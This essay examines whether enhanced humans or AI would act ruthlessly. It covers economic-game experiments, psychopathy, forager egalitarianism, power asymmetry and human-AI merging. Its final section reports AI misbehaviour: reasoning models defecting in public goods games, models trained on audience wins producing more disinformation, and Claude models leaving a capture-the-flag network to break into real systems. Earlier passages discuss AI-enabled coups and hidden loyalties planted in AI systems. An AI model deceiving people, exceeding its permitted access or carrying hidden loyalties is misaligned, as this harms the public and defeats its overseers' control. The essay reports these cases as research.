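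Cooperation collapsed, and by the tenth and last round between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing. In another version, players saw what the others had given and could pay to fine them. Each penalty point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. If each of the three contributors paid 2 tokens to assign the free rider two points, they would end up with 22 tokens each, and the six points would cut the free rider's earnings from 44 to 17.6. Free riding no longer paid, and in groups that stayed together 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round.

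The punishers could hardly have been punishing for their own future benefit. People also punished when Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, and Karl Sigmund (2007) points out in *Punish or perish?* that any free rider they reformed would then benefit only other people. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes an experiment in which withholding feedback until the last round made no significant difference to how much people punished.

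The players were angry, though, and anger can benefit a group even when the angry person doesn't care about its members. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, found that people inclined to free-ride also paid to punish others, so willingness to punish is poor evidence of a generous character.

Some apparent generosity may be confusion. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play a similar game with computers, which can't benefit from generosity, and many players still matched the computers' contributions. If these players misunderstood how to make the most money, their contributions are weak evidence of their motives. This objection applies less to offers in the ultimatum game because that game is so simple.

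Free riders are not a fixed type either. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) reports that most groups of five contained no defector, but groups of ten nearly always did. If defectors were a fixed share of the population, about a quarter of the groups of ten should have had none, even if only half the groups of five had none. Unless this was due to chance, some people who cooperate in a small group defect in a larger one.

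### When nobody seems to be watching

A more damaging objection is that people in a laboratory know somebody is studying them. A dictator who gives nothing may feel as if a professor is watching them keep the money.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed only the choices players had. In the ordinary game, 71% of his students gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the other player, 35% gave. When they could take up to five dollars, only 10% gave, and the typical student took $4.50. Many players apparently want to avoid looking greedy, and they stop giving when taking nothing is enough to do that. According to *Dictator games*, a page from FORRT, a project that tracks replications, Zhang and Ortmann later rechecked Engel's results and found them sound, except that Engel had missed the effect of letting players take money.

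The last version of List's experiment supports the optimists. Both players had earned their money by sorting post for half an hour, and the dictators could anonymously take some of a stranger's earnings, but 66% of them neither gave nor took anything.

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a dictator game on people who didn't know they were in one. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how an actor at a Las Vegas bus stop claimed to be late for the airport and gave a stranger $20 in casino chips. A second actor stood nearby, talking on the phone. The first actor told some people that they could split the chips with the second however they liked. None of the 60 people gave him any chips. The abstract concludes that experiments may substantially inflate generosity.

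The result is strong evidence that 28% doesn't measure everyday kindness. It is weaker evidence that people are selfish. The man on the phone hadn't asked for help and didn't seem to need it, and few moral codes require people to interrupt a stranger's call to share a windfall.

A lost wallet makes a clearer moral demand. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and public offices in 40 countries. The assistants claimed to have found them in the street and hurried away. Each wallet was a transparent case that held an owner's email address, a shopping list and a key, and some held money as well. The employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money, and 51% of those with about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland the team also tried a larger sum:

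| Money in the wallet | Employees who contacted the owner |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference, and the employees returned over 98% of the money in the wallets the team collected. Keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it holds more money, and Cohn and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. That motive concerns self-image, so Ghiselin might still call it selfish. The key is better evidence of altruism because it was useless to anyone except the owner, and including it raised the rate by 9.2 percentage points.

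The employees may have been following their employers' rules, and those in the least honest country reported only 14% of the wallets. But only 18% of 299 ordinary people and 29% of 279 leading economists predicted the pattern when the team asked them to guess the results for the United States. Most of the ordinary people, and about half of the economists, expected honesty to fall as the amount rose. People who think humans are basically selfish may be making the same mistake.

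### Higher stakes

People seem to be somewhat less generous when generosity costs them more, but they still give. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies with 3,233 players and found that larger sums reduced the share given in dictator games by 0.14 standard deviations, which is small, and had almost no effect on ultimatum offers. The reduction was greater when the sums differed more. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people promised part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. They pledged about 20% of a €1,000 prize, a smaller share than they pledged of a €5 prize. However, they probably would not win, so the promise was fairly cheap.

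When more money is at stake, people's willingness to act on anger seems to fall more than their generosity does. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* reports an experiment in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 41 cents to $410. Anyone who refused an offer lost the money, so refusing a tenth of the sum cost about 4 cents at the lowest stakes and $41 at the highest. As the sum grew, people became less and less likely to refuse a low offer, until almost nobody did.

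The most generous result came from an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each. The recipients spent over $6,400 on average on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on charity, according to *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023). Those who had to announce their spending on Twitter were about as generous as those who kept it private. But according to Big Think, the recipients had volunteered through the social media accounts of TED, the conference organisation, and had only three months to spend the money. The "others" also presumably included their own families and friends, whom even biologists with a very pessimistic view of human nature would expect them to favour.

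Gurven and Winking's *Collective Action in Action* compared how Tsimane villagers played these games with how much they shared food and helped one another at home, and found no robust correlation. No single score from the games measures how kind a person is. The experiments are better at ruling out the views that people care only about money and reputation, since such people wouldn't return a stranger's key, and that most people are reliably generous. People mostly behave decently when the situation calls for it, and quickly notice when it doesn't.

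### How common psychopaths are

The comparison with psychopaths is about a much smaller group. Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist, which scores 20 traits from 0 to 2 using interviews and the person's records. The usual cut-off is 30 out of 40. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies in 2021 and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but the estimate was only 1.2% in the studies that used Hare's checklist. The figure for American prisoners is about 20%. The estimates vary partly because psychopathy is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

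Even by the higher estimate, at least 95% of people are not psychopaths. This is evidence against the idea that evolution produces psychopaths as a rule, since it has had plenty of time to do so. But the estimate also raises the question of why natural selection hasn't eliminated them.

The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed an answer in 1995, in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*. She thought some people, whom she called primary sociopaths, inherit a tendency to lack guilt, shame and love, the emotions that keep most people honest. This lets them cheat without hesitation. Cheating is an advantage while cheats are rare, because their victims are trusting. As cheats multiply, people become wary and the advantage disappears. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a strategy depends on how common it is. She thought others, whom she called secondary sociopaths,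 turn to cheating because of a harsh upbringing or poor prospects, so their numbers would vary with social conditions.

Suppose that two honest people who do business gain 10 each. A cheat who fools an honest partner gains 15 and leaves the partner with nothing. If the partner sees through the cheat in time, the cheat loses 5 and the partner finds somebody else to trade with. People share warnings, so the chance of exposure starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points for every 1% of the population who cheat. Cheats are too rare to meet each other often, so their average gain is

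15 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 15 − 20e

where e is the chance of exposure.

| Share of cheats | Chance of exposure | Average gain, cheats | Average gain, honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 12 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 20% | 11 | 9.8 |
| 3% | 25% | 10 | 9.8 |
| 4% | 30% | 9 | 9.7 |
| 5% | 35% | 8 | 9.7 |

If these gains lead to more surviving children, cheats spread when they make up less than about 3% of the population and decline above that. The numbers are invented, and others would give a different balance. For example, if warnings spread half as well, so that each extra 1% of cheats added only 2.5 percentage points to the chance of exposure, cheats would settle at about 7%. Anything that makes cheats harder to recognise, such as life among strangers, would therefore let more of them prosper.

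The example also assumes that people stay vigilant, and Sigmund explains why they may not. Punishing cheats puts people at a slight disadvantage, so those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others gradually replace the punishers, until too few are left to deter anyone. In his model the cheats then take over completely, a far worse outcome than the example's 3%.

### Strategy or disorder

Many psychiatrists and neuroscientists think that psychopaths simply have something wrong with them. Brain scans of psychopaths often show differences in the amygdala, which helps people feel fear and recognise distress, and in the prefrontal cortex. In a 2004 experiment, James Blair and colleagues showed people eight numbers, ten times each. Pressing a key won points for four of the numbers and lost points for the other four. Psychopaths learned the winning numbers as well as other people did, but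 kept pressing for the losing ones, even when the losses were large. A child who learns that poorly from punishment may never learn to stop hitting other children. It is hard to see how learning so poorly from punishment would help a cheat, who needs to know when to stop.

Another experiment fits Mealey's account better. Lindsay Drayton and colleagues (2018) showed 106 prisoners pictures of a room in which a figure could see only some of the dots on the walls. Most people are slower to count the dots they see themselves when the figure sees a different number, because they can't help noticing its point of view. The more psychopathic prisoners slowed down less. Yet when they had to report how many dots the figure saw, they were no worse than the others at ignoring their own view. They could evidently take somebody else's perspective when they needed to and ignore it when they didn't, which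 would help a swindler.

If psychopathy results from faulty development, psychopaths should show other signs of it, such as left-handedness, which is somewhat more common in several disorders that begin in early brain development. In 2021, Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues found no clear difference in handedness between people with high and low psychopathy scores. Daniel Krupp and colleagues found in 2012 that in a group of violent Canadian offenders, the more psychopathic ones were less likely to have harmed relatives. Hamilton's rule predicts this if psychopathy is an evolved strategy, but these offenders may also have lived apart from their families and had fewer chances to attack them.

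Mealey's theory depends on whether psychopaths in the past left at least as many descendants as other people, and nobody has records of that. Convicted criminals in Sweden have more children than other people, but most criminals aren't psychopaths, and birth patterns in modern Sweden may not match those of the Stone Age. The theory may also fit one half of the checklist better than the other, because cold manipulation looks more like a strategy than reckless impulsiveness does, which looks more like a fault.

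Neither theory supports the idea that evolution makes everyone ruthless. If psychopathy is a disorder, normal development produces a conscience. If it is a strategy, it works only because most people are trustworthy enough to make cheating them worthwhile. Mealey's theory is more worrying because it implies that selection can maintain a ruthless minority.

### Groups that restrain bullies

Some people who aren't psychopaths would also like to dominate everyone else. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why they so seldom succeed among nomadic foragers, who usually have no chiefs and share large game widely. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he concluded that foragers want power as much as other people do but dislike being bossed around even more, so they gang up on anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

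Foragers first use mockery against a man who tries to dominate the group. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people complain that a successful hunter's catch is a bag of bones, and they told the anthropologist Richard Lee that they do this to stop young men from becoming arrogant. If ridicule fails, a group may ignore the man's orders, move away without him or, as a last resort, kill him. Lee recorded the killing of a man called Twi, who had killed others. His neighbours ambushed him in broad daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows as he lay dying. After he died, the women and men stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared responsibility. Boehm found reports of executions in about half of the 50 foraging societies he later examined.

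He argued that this went on long enough to change human nature. Men who couldn't control themselves died young or lost their share of the meat, while those whose conscience made them feel the group's rules as their own stayed out of trouble. Punishment by people who were often acting in their own interest could have produced people who are decent even when alone. Conscience would then have come from fear of the group, but it would still be real.

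The evidence comes mostly from foragers of the last two centuries, who may not resemble their distant ancestors. Some foragers, such as the peoples of the north-west coast of North America, had nobles and slaves. And if Boehm is right that groups still have to suppress the urge to dominate, then the urge never went away.

### Less temper, more planning

The primatologist Richard Wrangham took up the idea in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) to explain how humans can be so peaceful in a crowded train and yet organise massacres. He distinguishes two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is a hot response to a threat or an insult, like a punch in a bar. Proactive aggression is planned and often calm, like an ambush. Chimpanzees come to blows within their own communities hundreds of times more often than people do. Humans have very little reactive aggression by comparison, but a great deal of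 proactive aggression.

Wrangham thinks that humans domesticated themselves. Once people had language, weaker men could quietly agree to kill a violent bully at little risk to themselves. Over thousands of generations, these executions bred out hot tempers, much as breeders tame animals by getting rid of the ones that bite. There was enough time for this to happen. If hot-tempered men left 5% fewer descendants than others each generation, and sons always had their fathers' temperament, hot-tempered men would fall from half of all men to 1% in about 90 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. Real temperament depends on many genes and on upbringing, so the change would have been slower, but *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years.

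As evidence, Wrangham points out that humans differ from their extinct relatives in some of the ways that dogs differ from wolves, with shorter faces and smaller teeth. In a Russian experiment that began in 1959, foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and patches of white fur. But the foxes came from fur farms where some animals already had such traits, and cooking could also explain smaller human teeth. The self-domestication theory is plausible, but the claim that executions drove it is much harder to test, because skulls can't show who killed whom.

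If Wrangham is right, the process that made people gentle required planned killing, so it would not have bred out the ability to plan a killing. It would have favoured men who could keep calm, form alliances and strike when they were sure to win. In enhanced humans, this kind of aggression is a greater concern than bad temper, because an enhancement that improved self-control and planning might reduce brawls but make wars more efficient.

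### Minds with another history

The evidence suggests that people have a mixture of motives, and that different situations bring out different ones. Most people have some real concern for others, strong feelings about fairness, a preference for their own side and a wish to do better than their neighbours. Enhanced people would start with the same mixture. As a claim about motives, Premise 1 is therefore false for most people and roughly true for a small minority.

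However, the experiments don't really address Hendrycks's claim that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards *other* species, because everyone in these studies was dealing with fellow humans. Gossip and ridicule protect people who belong to the group. They have never done much to protect cattle, and they might do as little to protect ordinary people if enhanced humans came to believe that they had a higher moral status.

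The findings carry over to AI even less well. An employee returns a wallet because keeping it would feel like theft, and that feeling has a long history, perhaps including the deaths of many men like Twi. A language model has no such history. It learned from human writing instead, and neither the generosity of the Ache nor the violence of chimpanzees is good evidence about what it learned.

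## Does cooperation still pay when one side is far more powerful?

The players in those experiments were roughly equal. None of them could take a partner's money by force, and outside the laboratory they all relied on other people for food, work and safety. The prospect of ruthlessness is most alarming in people who rely on nobody. A small group of enhanced people might command superintelligent AI, or merge with it through brain implants, and have machines grow their food, run their factories and fight their wars. They would then have much less to lose by mistreating everyone else.

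### When self-interest is enough

Game theory can show how much less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that the Warwick students played, a player's payoff in each round is R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and T when the player defects against a cooperator. T is the largest of these and P the smallest. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. The weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one is δ (delta). It is close to 1 for a patient player in a relationship that will probably last, and lower for one who is impatient or about to leave.

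A player who always cooperates earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T once and P in every later round, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the next round has to count at least half as much as this one. But a side that grows stronger can manage better alone, so a breakdown in cooperation costs it less. In the formula, its own P rises. If δ is simply the chance that the relationship continues for another round, the requirement can also be given as an average number of rounds:

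| What the stronger side earns alone | Smallest δ that supports cooperation | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 or more | none | – |

At 3 or more, the stronger side does at least as well alone as by cooperating, so self-interest gives it no reason to cooperate. People who expected to live for centuries might be extremely patient, but patience wouldn't change this.

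Power can also make betrayal more tempting. Suppose the stronger side could gain 20 instead of 5 by seizing its partner's property. Cooperating would then be the better choice only if δ were at least about 0.89, even if the stronger side earned only 1 on its own. If it earned 2.8 on its own, δ would have to be at least about 0.99.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation either. With the Warwick students' payoffs, the condition required only an 8% chance of another round, yet most of the students cooperated little when the chance was 50%.

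Hendrycks's doubts about reciprocity between humans and machines fit the bottom row of the table. In that case, only motives or institutions could restrain the stronger side. It might care about the weaker side, as parents care about a baby who can't repay them, or courts and rival powers might punish it for betrayal. The foragers Boehm described could kill a bully with a few poisoned arrows, but that wouldn't work against someone with an army of robots.

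Governments with a lot of oil offer a partial test, because they can pay their soldiers without taxing their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over much longer periods, found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have the effect that Ross attributed to oil, but on a larger scale, since a government whose machines did all the work would have little financial reason to keep its people healthy or educated. Norway suggests that institutions can survive the loss of this incentive if they are already strong, although its government still needs Norwegians to staff the police and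 the army.

### Gorillas, whales and cattle

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses humans' power over other animals to illustrate the danger of AI. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The "gorilla problem" is his name for the question of whether humans can avoid the same position. Although Russell doesn't expect machines to be predators, he explains in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a disaster would require only a very capable machine and people who had described their wishes to it badly.

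An apex predator, such as a lion, has no natural predators but still depends on its prey. *Long‐term data reveal fitness costs of anthropogenic prey depletion*, a study of African wild dogs, notes that the density of prey usually limits the number of apex carnivores. If lions kill too many antelopes, they go hungry and raise fewer cubs, which gives the antelopes a chance to recover.

Humans have largely escaped this limit. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) found in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* that people hunt, fish or collect almost 15,000 species of vertebrates, up to 300 times as many species as other predators do across the same area. People take many of these animals as pets or for medicine, and when one species collapses they turn to another.

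*Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators* (Geng, Mammides and colleagues, 2026) used camera traps to compare forest sites in south-western China. Sites with dholes (wild dogs), golden cats or clouded leopards had 33% more species than sites with human hunters. Prey stayed away up to 2.6 times as long after a hunter passed as after one of these predators. The researchers matched the sites for terrain and disturbance, but there were only 21 hunter sites, and predators may prefer forests rich in prey. Still, comparing beings that need nothing from their victims to apex predators seems, if anything, to understate the harm they would do.

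The historical record is worse. Some 50,000 years ago, the world had many more giant animals, such as mammoths and ground sloths. Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). Scientists have long argued about whether people or the climate killed them, but Svenning and colleagues find strong evidence that people did and little evidence that the climate did. The surviving species also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95%.

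The hunters needn't have intended any of this. If a herd of 100,000 slow-breeding animals grows by 3% a year and hunters kill 4%, the herd shrinks by only 1% a year. A hunter might hardly notice that in a lifetime, but after a thousand years about four animals are left.

Humans make up 36% of the world's mammals by weight, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet* reports that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million since 1850.

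The livestock figure should worry anyone who hopes to survive by being useful. There are vastly more cattle than there would be if people had no use for them, but people decide how the cattle live and when they die. Usefulness brings good treatment only if the weaker side can refuse to cooperate, which cattle can't do.

However, people have also protected animals that can do nothing for them. Conservationists counted about 250 mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains in 1981 and just over 600 in 2015–16. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe has about 19 times as many wolves as in the 1960s, although wolves kill sheep and people once worked hard to exterminate them. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986, gave whales some protection. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), the total weight of marine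 mammals has risen moderately in recent decades but is still about 70% below its 1850s level.

Most of this kindness came late, after the damage had made the animals rare, and from societies rich enough to afford it. It gives some hope that powerful beings with human emotions would come to treat the weak kindly, but less hope that they would do so before harming them. It is also poor evidence about AI, which might not feel anything like the affection people feel for gorillas.

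Ordinary humans have advantages that gorillas lacked. People are building AI deliberately and can refuse to build the dangerous kinds, whereas gorillas' ancestors couldn't choose what their descendants would be like. Enhanced people would also have close ties to ordinary humans that humans never had to gorillas. They would have unenhanced parents, friends and perhaps children, and could talk and make laws with them.

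### What the weak could still trade

Economists have a more hopeful answer. By the principle of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a powerful group's machines can write 100 programs or grow 50 baskets of food, while an ordinary person can write one program or grow two baskets. The machines give up two programs for each basket they grow, while the person gives up only half a program.

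They can therefore trade one program for one basket. The person grows two baskets in an hour and exchanges them for two programs, twice as many as the person could have written in that time. The group gives two programs for food that would have taken it the time it needs to write four. Both sides gain, although the machines are 25 times better at farming.

The gain from trade may be too small to bother with. Here it is two programs, worth 72 seconds of the machines' time, so the group does better without the trade if ordering and checking the food takes longer than that. The principle also doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but once tractors and lorries arrived, their work was often worth less than their feed.

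The biggest problem is that comparative advantage only makes trading better than leaving the other side alone, and a powerful group could also rob the other side. If the person's land and water would let the machines write ten more programs an hour, the group would gain five times as much by taking the land and water as by trading.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a tradition of settling disputes without killing. When about 900 Māori arrived with guns in 1835, the Moriori met in council and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. The Moriori could offer nothing that the invaders wanted more than the land.

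One reply to this pessimism is that a superintelligence could find far better resources elsewhere. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that captured the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay that a billionaire with $170 billion would lose the same proportion by giving you $77, and that you shouldn't expect the money. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the loss being small is enough to protect the Earth. But many billionaires do give money away, and a superintelligence that cared about humans even slightly might accept so small a loss.

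People have sometimes paid far more to help others who could not force them to. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, though the Africans it protected had no way to make Britain act. Britain had been one of the biggest slave-trading nations until 1807, so the example suggests that powerful people's motives can improve, not that they start out good. Enhanced people would probably care about others at least slightly, which is enough to leave them some sunlight, but an AI may not care at all.

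### Whether power corrupts

Enhanced people might stop caring about others if they became far more powerful. Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt, and *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* describes how some psychologists explain this. Poorer people, they argue, know they have to rely on others, so they pay more attention to other people's feelings and help them more. If that is right, people who needed nobody should care about others the least.

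Paul Piff and colleagues reported support for this idea in 2012. They watched 274 cars at a crossroads in the San Francisco area and found that about 30% of drivers of the most expensive-looking cars cut in ahead of others, compared with fewer than 10% of those in the cheapest-looking ones. According to *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, they also found that upper-class people were more likely to take valued goods from others, lie in negotiations and cheat to win a prize. But when the researchers prompted people to think about the benefits of greed, the class difference disappeared.

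These famous findings have held up badly. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) repeated the two traffic studies with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* tested the claim about negotiations, and in most samples higher-class people were less likely to act unethically. *Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,106 estimates covering a wide range of helpful behaviour, found that higher-class people were slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative, according to a summary by Kara-Yakoubian (2025).

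Wealth is not the same as power over others, though. A rich driver still has to obey the police. A 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues came closer to testing power itself. It found that feeling powerful made people more selfish only if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves. This suggests that power brings out the character people already have more than it corrupts them.

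Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put people in charge of dividing money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but the difference didn't last. So power may also corrupt people somewhat. Both experiments gave people trivial amounts of power for a short time, and researchers can't ethically give volunteers enough power to do serious harm.

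### Malevolent people with obedient machines

If power mostly reveals character, who gets it matters a great deal. Ana Sanz-García's analysis put the rate of psychopathy at 4.5% among adults in general and 12.9% in samples from certain occupations, including managers. In 2022 Jürgen Maier and colleagues gave candidates for German state parliaments a short questionnaire about "dark" traits. The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had on a scale from 1 to 5, a large difference. Both results rely heavily on questionnaires. Karen Landay and colleagues combined earlier studies in 2019 and found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders, and slightly less effective once they did.

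Some people also want to hurt others even when doing so harms themselves. In a survey of more than 37,000 people that Morten Moshagen and colleagues released in 2024, 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Nearly 17% said they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to go to hell with them. Many were probably thinking of a particular enemy, and they might not act on their answers. But such spite is worse than self-interest for anyone at a powerful person's mercy, because purely self-interested rulers would leave people alone if hurting them brought no benefit, while spiteful rulers might hurt them even if doing so harmed their own interests.

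Until now, even the most brutal dictators have needed other people to carry out their orders. The coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader could replace reluctant soldiers and officials with machines that never refuse. They also worry that someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that would persist even after a government put those systems in charge of its weapons. They recommend that independent experts check AI systems for such loyalties, and that no single person be able to direct the most capable systems.

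Sharing control of a superintelligence could reduce the risk of a psychopath controlling it. If one manager had control, and the 12.9% figure applied, the chance that this person was a psychopath would be roughly one in eight. If five independently chosen managers shared control and any decision needed three votes, the chance that psychopaths had a majority would be about 1.8%. A manipulative member who could pick the others would undo most of this benefit.

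Developers could also build AI that refuses some orders. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But such an AI could also refuse a legitimate government's orders if it misjudged the situation. If an AI is perfectly obedient, everything depends on the character of whoever gives the orders. An AI with its own conscience would protect against bad owners, but only if its developers got the conscience right. Althaus and Baumann's proposals for embryo selection would do little about either problem, because the people who will first control superintelligent AI may already be adults.

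### Humans and AI as one organism

Merging with AI might seem to solve the problem, because neither partner could then prosper by ruining the other. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as a unit. Something similar happened when two kinds of microbe that once lived separately merged into the ancestor of animal and plant cells. One of them became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

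Natural selection can act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs differ, reproduce together and pass on their differences. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests this would be easy to arrange. A society could require everyone to carry an AI device and give each child a device with software copied from the parents' devices. Families that worked well with their devices might then have more children, which would spread both their genes and the software.

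Rainey describes an experiment with bacteria that shows how selection on pairs can protect the weaker partner. His colleagues put red and green bacteria in 60 small wells, where the green ones grew faster. Every two days the researchers discarded the 30 communities with the most uneven mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, both colours were still there. When the researchers instead chose which communities to keep at random, green took over every well. The slower red bacteria survived because an outside party selected the balanced communities, and an institution would have to do roughly the same for humans living with AI.

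It would take much longer with people. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take nearly 900 years, and AI developers now replace their models every few months. Families would also have to pass down their own software instead of downloading whatever was best. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes a faster possibility. A company could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy the system to start new branches, and hire people to work under it. Competition would then favour the companies whose systems spread best, and these companies would probably keep the employees who followed the AI's instructions.

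Sharing a fate with AI wouldn't make humans its equals. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus, and Rainey warns that humans could likewise become "essential but subordinate". Hochberg says in *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because many of evolution's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more stable forms of life. But the stability of the whole is little comfort to people who expect to be the subordinate part. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a human and an AI could evolve as a unit without becoming a single mind, so the human might still be aware of having lost control.

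A merger also wouldn't protect anyone outside it. The cells in a lion's body cooperate almost perfectly, and this makes the lion better at catching antelopes. If only some people merged with AI, the interests they shared with it would give the merged beings no reason to be kind to everyone else. The people who hadn't merged would still depend on those beings' motives and on whatever laws they were willing to obey.

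## Do today's AI systems act ruthlessly or in their own interest?

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, or people who have merged with one, but researchers have observed current AI systems in thousands of tests and several real incidents. A system that harms people to finish a task may only be careless. It would be ruthless if it continued after learning that people would get hurt, and self-interested if it acted to protect or enrich itself. Words such as "reckless" and "deceptive" describe what a system did, without implying that it has motives.

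### Playing games for points

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested language models on a game that economists play with people. Each of four players got 100 points and could keep them or put them all into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Contributing therefore left a player 50 points worse off and each of the other three 50 points better off. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time. OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out long workings before it answers, contributed 20% of the time. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in five or six steps, it contributed about half as often.

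David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found something similar in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). They had language models play a repeated public goods game in which the models could join a group whose members paid to reward contributors or punish free riders. Some ordinary language models kept cooperating at a high level, while the o1 series of reasoning models struggled to cooperate.

The cleverer models behaved more selfishly in these studies, the opposite of what happened with the Warwick students, but they may not be greedier. In a one-off game, keeping the points is the textbook answer, which a model trained on exam problems may simply be giving. The points are also worthless to a model, so keeping them is poor evidence that it wants anything. Li and Shirado's repeated games are more worrying, because groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. An AI system that managed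 a shared fishery in this way could ruin it without being greedy. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and the differences between models are large, as they were in Vallinder and Hughes's generational experiment.

### Harming others to finish a task

Competition for an audience can teach a model to mislead people. For *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audience members chose between competing messages, and the training reinforced the winners. In the headline results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. If 2 posts in 100 had contained disinformation before training, nearly 6 would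 have contained it afterwards. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But language models played the audience, and real people might reward deception more or less than they did.

Testers use capture-the-flag exercises to find out whether a model could help hackers. The model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents that year, involving real people, in which Claude models left the practice network and broke into real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

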